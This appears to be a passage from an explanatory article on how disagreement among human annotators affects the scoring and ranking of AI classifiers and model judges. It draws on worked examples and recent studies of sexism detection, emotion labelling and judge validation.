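When two systems are close, a few labels can decide which one leads. Suppose models A and B each label 200 comments as abusive or not abusive. They give the same label to 180 of them. On the other 20, A matches the answer key on 11 and B on nine, so A leads by two. A reviewer then changes three disputed labels in the key, all on comments where A had matched and B had not. B now matches on 12 of the 20 and A on eight, so B leads by four.

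| | Original key | Three labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 172 (86.0%) | 169 (84.5%) |
| Model B | 170 (85.0%) | 173 (86.5%) |

Each change takes one correct answer from A and gives one to B, so three changes move the gap by six. Changing the label of a comment on which the models agree would raise or lower both scores equally. A developer can therefore check the most important labels quickly by starting with the 20 comments on which the models differ.

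Those labels may change even if no reviewer intervenes. Suppose that 12 of the 20 gold labels won by a single vote, A matched seven of those 12, and opinion on each of the 12 comments is split 55 to 45. A new panel of five would have about a 49 per cent chance of reversing each label. If the other eight labels stayed the same, a new vote on all 12 comments would put B ahead about 38 per cent of the time and produce a tie about 23 per cent of the time. A's one-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that A is better.

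Money for labels is sometimes better spent on covering more comments than on collecting more votes on each one. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 labels, and each annotator is independently right 70 per cent of the time. Model A's true accuracy is five percentage points higher than model B's, and the models disagree on a fifth of the comments.

| Use of 1,000 labels | Accuracy of the key | Expected lead for A | Typical chance error | Chance that A comes out ahead |
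|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comments, one label each | 70% | 2.0 points | 1.4 points | About 92% |
| 200 comments, five labels each | 84% | 3.4 points | 3.2 points | About 86% |

The one-label key has many more errors, but it ranks the two models correctly more often because the errors average out over a larger test. This supports TREC's practice of using one assessor for each topic. The calculation fails if annotators share mistakes with one of the models, and it applies only to ranking. Developers need several labels per comment to report how accurate a model is or which comments people disagree on.

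### Giving partial credit for doubtful labels

A majority vote treats a three-to-two result as if everyone had agreed. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, keep the doubt in the score. Their method estimates each annotator's error rates in much the same way as Dawid and Skene's, then calculates the probability that an answer is correct, partly correct or incorrect. If those probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and a partly correct answer earns half a point, the system receives

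0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75

Under a conventional key, the answer would count as correct and earn the full point. With partial credit, a small change in the votes changes the score slightly instead of by a whole point.

Bonagiri and colleagues measured stability by repeatedly dropping some of the annotators and ranking the systems again. They used four datasets, including one in which 65 people judged six chatbots' answers to a set of questions called MT-Bench. Pairs of these annotators agreed only 53 per cent of the time. A chatbot's rank typically varied by 0.26 places under majority voting, 0.22 under Dawid and Skene's method and 0.20 under the new method, STABLEVAL. Ranks were most stable under STABLEVAL, but they changed little under any of the three methods.

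With all the annotators included, majority voting and STABLEVAL ranked the six chatbots in the same order but scored them differently. Vicuna, which ranked fourth, rose from 0.478 to 0.622, so a developer who required a score of at least 0.6 would have accepted it under only one of the two methods.

The way the researchers counted ties did change which model came first, even though the annotators' votes stayed the same. The annotators had compared answers in pairs, so the researchers had to convert each result into a label for a single answer. GPT-4 narrowly beat GPT-3.5 Turbo when ties counted as partly correct, but GPT-3.5 Turbo led by 0.939 to 0.930 when ties counted as wins.

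On two of the other datasets, all the methods produced perfectly stable rankings, but this was an easy test because each dataset compared only two systems with a clear gap between them. The smallest dataset had two annotators and 39 medical summaries by six systems. STABLEVAL swapped the top two systems there, but one had only five summaries and the other six. Its rankings were also less stable than majority voting's, because it had too few labels to estimate the annotators' error rates reliably.

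A ranking can also be stable without being accurate. In simulations where the researchers knew the truth, Dawid and Skene's method estimated the systems' scores more accurately than STABLEVAL did, although STABLEVAL's rankings were at least as stable. Both methods assume that annotators make independent errors. If every annotator prefers the more confident of two answers, the systems will be ranked by confidence, and dropping half the annotators won't change the ranking.

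### Similar scores, opposite errors

Two systems can score similarly against the same answer key and still behave very differently. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found an example when studying how systems detect sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect (Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic) labelled each comment, and they disagreed on 34 per cent of the 6,731 comments.

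The study compared GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with smaller Arabic models trained on part of the dataset. On 1,347 test comments, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 score of 0.799 against the majority labels, and AraBERT, one of the smaller models, scored 0.771. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on sexist and non-sexist comments, and a perfect score is 1. When Bazaid and Zubiaga combined each model's repeated runs into one decision per comment, the difference between the two models was small enough to be due to chance.

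False alarms made up 71 to 86 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, compared with 42 to 58 per cent of the smaller models' errors. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3 to 11 per cent of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist, while the smaller models missed 12 to 26 per cent. Of 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 "not sexist". The smaller models more often missed implicit sexism, such as a generalisation about women in the middle of a long story.

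A platform can't use the overall score to choose between the models, because the choice depends on how it handles flagged comments. If it sends them to a human moderator, it might prefer GPT-5.6 Terra, since a moderator can dismiss a false alarm. A platform that deletes flagged comments automatically might prefer a smaller model to avoid removing ordinary religious discussion.

The verdict also depends on which annotators made the answer key. Two of the three Moroccan annotators labelled more than half of the comments sexist, and GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with each of them 83 to 85 per cent of the time. It agreed with the third, who labelled only 35 per cent sexist, 73 per cent of the time. Each smaller model's agreement rate varied by no more than three points across the three annotators. If the project had hired only the third annotator, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy would have been at least ten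 points lower, while the smaller models' accuracy would hardly have changed.

All the models made more errors on comments that divided the annotators. GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller models were wrong on 30 to 45 per cent of those comments, compared with 9 to 23 per cent of the unanimous ones. In some of the errors on divided comments, the model's label matched the outvoted annotator's.

### Scoring against the spread of labels

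A test can give credit for reflecting such disagreement by comparing a system's output with everyone's labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga used the Manhattan distance, which for a yes-or-no label is

2 × |s − ŝ|

Here s is the share of annotators who chose "sexist" and ŝ is the share the system predicts. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators would call a comment sexist. One system is certain that the comment is sexist, and another puts the probability at 45 per cent. Judged against the majority label, the first system is right and the second is wrong. Judged against the spread of labels, the second system does better, because its distance is 0.3 and the first system's is 0.8.

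A different answer key can change how AI systems rank. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, for which six people labelled each tweet. The team that came first when the organisers scored a single answer per tweet came 14th to 16th when they scored predictions of how the six people's labels were split.

Scoring systems against individual annotators' opinions instead of the majority's can also lower their scores considerably. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon and colleagues did this after estimating each annotator's stable opinion, allowing for careless slips. One system for detecting toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.73 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The system itself was unchanged, but the lower score reflects how often a user would disagree with it, including cases where no single answer could satisfy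 everyone.

Scoring models against the spread of votes can also reveal progress that majority labels hide. For *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) trained models to detect arguments with an unstated step. In one example, someone rejects a COVID vaccine in a tweet because they hope to have babies, which makes sense only if the reader supplies the false premise that the vaccine causes infertility. Five people labelled each of 1,482 tweets. Every fine-tuned model scored about 0.67 against the majority labels, whatever features or type of label it used. A model designed to predict how the five votes would divide did no worse on that measure and predicted the disagreement better than the others.

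Because people disagree, some error against individual annotators is unavoidable. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows that estimates of this limit for a whole dataset are uncertain when there are few annotators, which makes it hard to tell whether a system has reached it. If 70 per cent of people would choose one of two labels, three annotators will all give the same label 37 per cent of the time, and the item will look as if everyone agrees on it.

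Inoshita tried several statistical corrections on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with an average of 3.4 annotators each. For seven broad emotions, the estimated unavoidable error ranged from 26 to 39 per cent. Depending on the analysis, unavoidable disagreement accounted for 38 to 103 per cent of one system's errors. The upper figure is impossible, since a system can't make fewer errors than the unavoidable minimum. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about a third of that system's errors were unavoidable.

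Scoring against the spread therefore needs more labels per item than ranking two systems does. Even with a hundred labels per item, as in ChaosNLI, a common mistake counts the same as a reasonable minority reading. If 60 per cent of a crowd believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a system that gives Sydney a probability of 60 per cent matches the spread, while one that is certain of Canberra scores badly. The spread also depends on who is in the crowd, so a different crowd could change the ranking again. Knowing the spread also doesn't settle whether a moderator should remove a comment that 45 per cent of people find sexist.

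A system can also match the spread of annotators' labels better on average without learning which items divide people. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained some of the smaller models on the share of annotators who had chosen each label. This usually brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' labels on divided comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The best model scored only 0.67 at telling divided comments from unanimous ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.6 for a simple program based on word counts.

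### Checking a model judge against people

A model judge replaces human labels, so developers usually want evidence that it can be trusted. They often collect several human labels for each item in a sample, take the majority and count how often the judge matches it. If the agreement is high, they use the judge on thousands of new answers. As evidence of accuracy, this is circular, because the check assumes that the human majority is right. A judge therefore scores lower when it corrects the crowd's mistakes than when it repeats them. The choice of key can greatly distort the result. Cecil and Freedman's judge had a precision of 2 per cent against unanimous first-pass labels and 90 per cent after experts had reviewed the disputes.

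It is also hard to know how much agreement is enough. A judge that matches the majority on 80 per cent of items may be poor on an easy task and excellent on one where people often disagree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with individual people instead:

1. Have at least three people label the same sample of items.
2. Set one person's labels aside, and measure how well that person and the judge each match the remaining people.
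3. Repeat this for each person. The judge wins a comparison if it does at least as well as the person, after an allowance for being cheaper, and if chance is an unlikely explanation.
4. Accept the judge as a substitute if it wins at least half of the comparisons.

This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement with a majority. It also avoids the uneven scoring in Allen's study of fact-checkers, because it compares the judge and each person with the same remaining annotators. However, it tests only whether the judge is a good substitute for these annotators, who may themselves be wrong.

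In the earlier example, A and B flag every swear word and C is always right. A judge that also flags every swear word matches A and B on all ten comments, while C matches them on only six, so the judge beats C. It ties with A and B because its labels are identical to theirs. A judge that is always right ties with all three. Ten comments are too few for the test's statistical part, but a larger sample with the same pattern would favour the judge that repeats the majority's mistake.

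Agreement can also mislead when an item has several acceptable ratings. Suppose a person and a judge both think a chatbot's answer could reasonably score three or four out of five. If each has to choose one number, the person may pick three and the judge four, which counts as a disagreement even though they have the same opinion. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) recommends letting people mark every rating they consider reasonable. In experiments on 11 rating tasks, the usual method of forcing a single choice sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31 per cent worse than the one selected by the paper's method. However, a careless rater who marks every option as reasonable makes any judge look good.

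A judge that matches the majority may still be a poor guide to how much people disagree. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four language models label the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the models' spread of labels differed from people's by an average of 0.45 to 0.59. An older, smaller model trained on the same dataset came much closer, at 0.30. The four models' uncertainty about a comment correlated only weakly with how much people disagreed about it (0.20 to 0.24).

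Inoshita and colleagues point out that asking one model 40 times differs from asking 40 people, because the model's answers vary through randomness rather than different lives and opinions. Each comment had only three to five human labels, so some of the measured difference comes from chance in the human sample. Even so, a developer who replaces five annotators with five runs of one model shouldn't treat a unanimous result as five independent votes.
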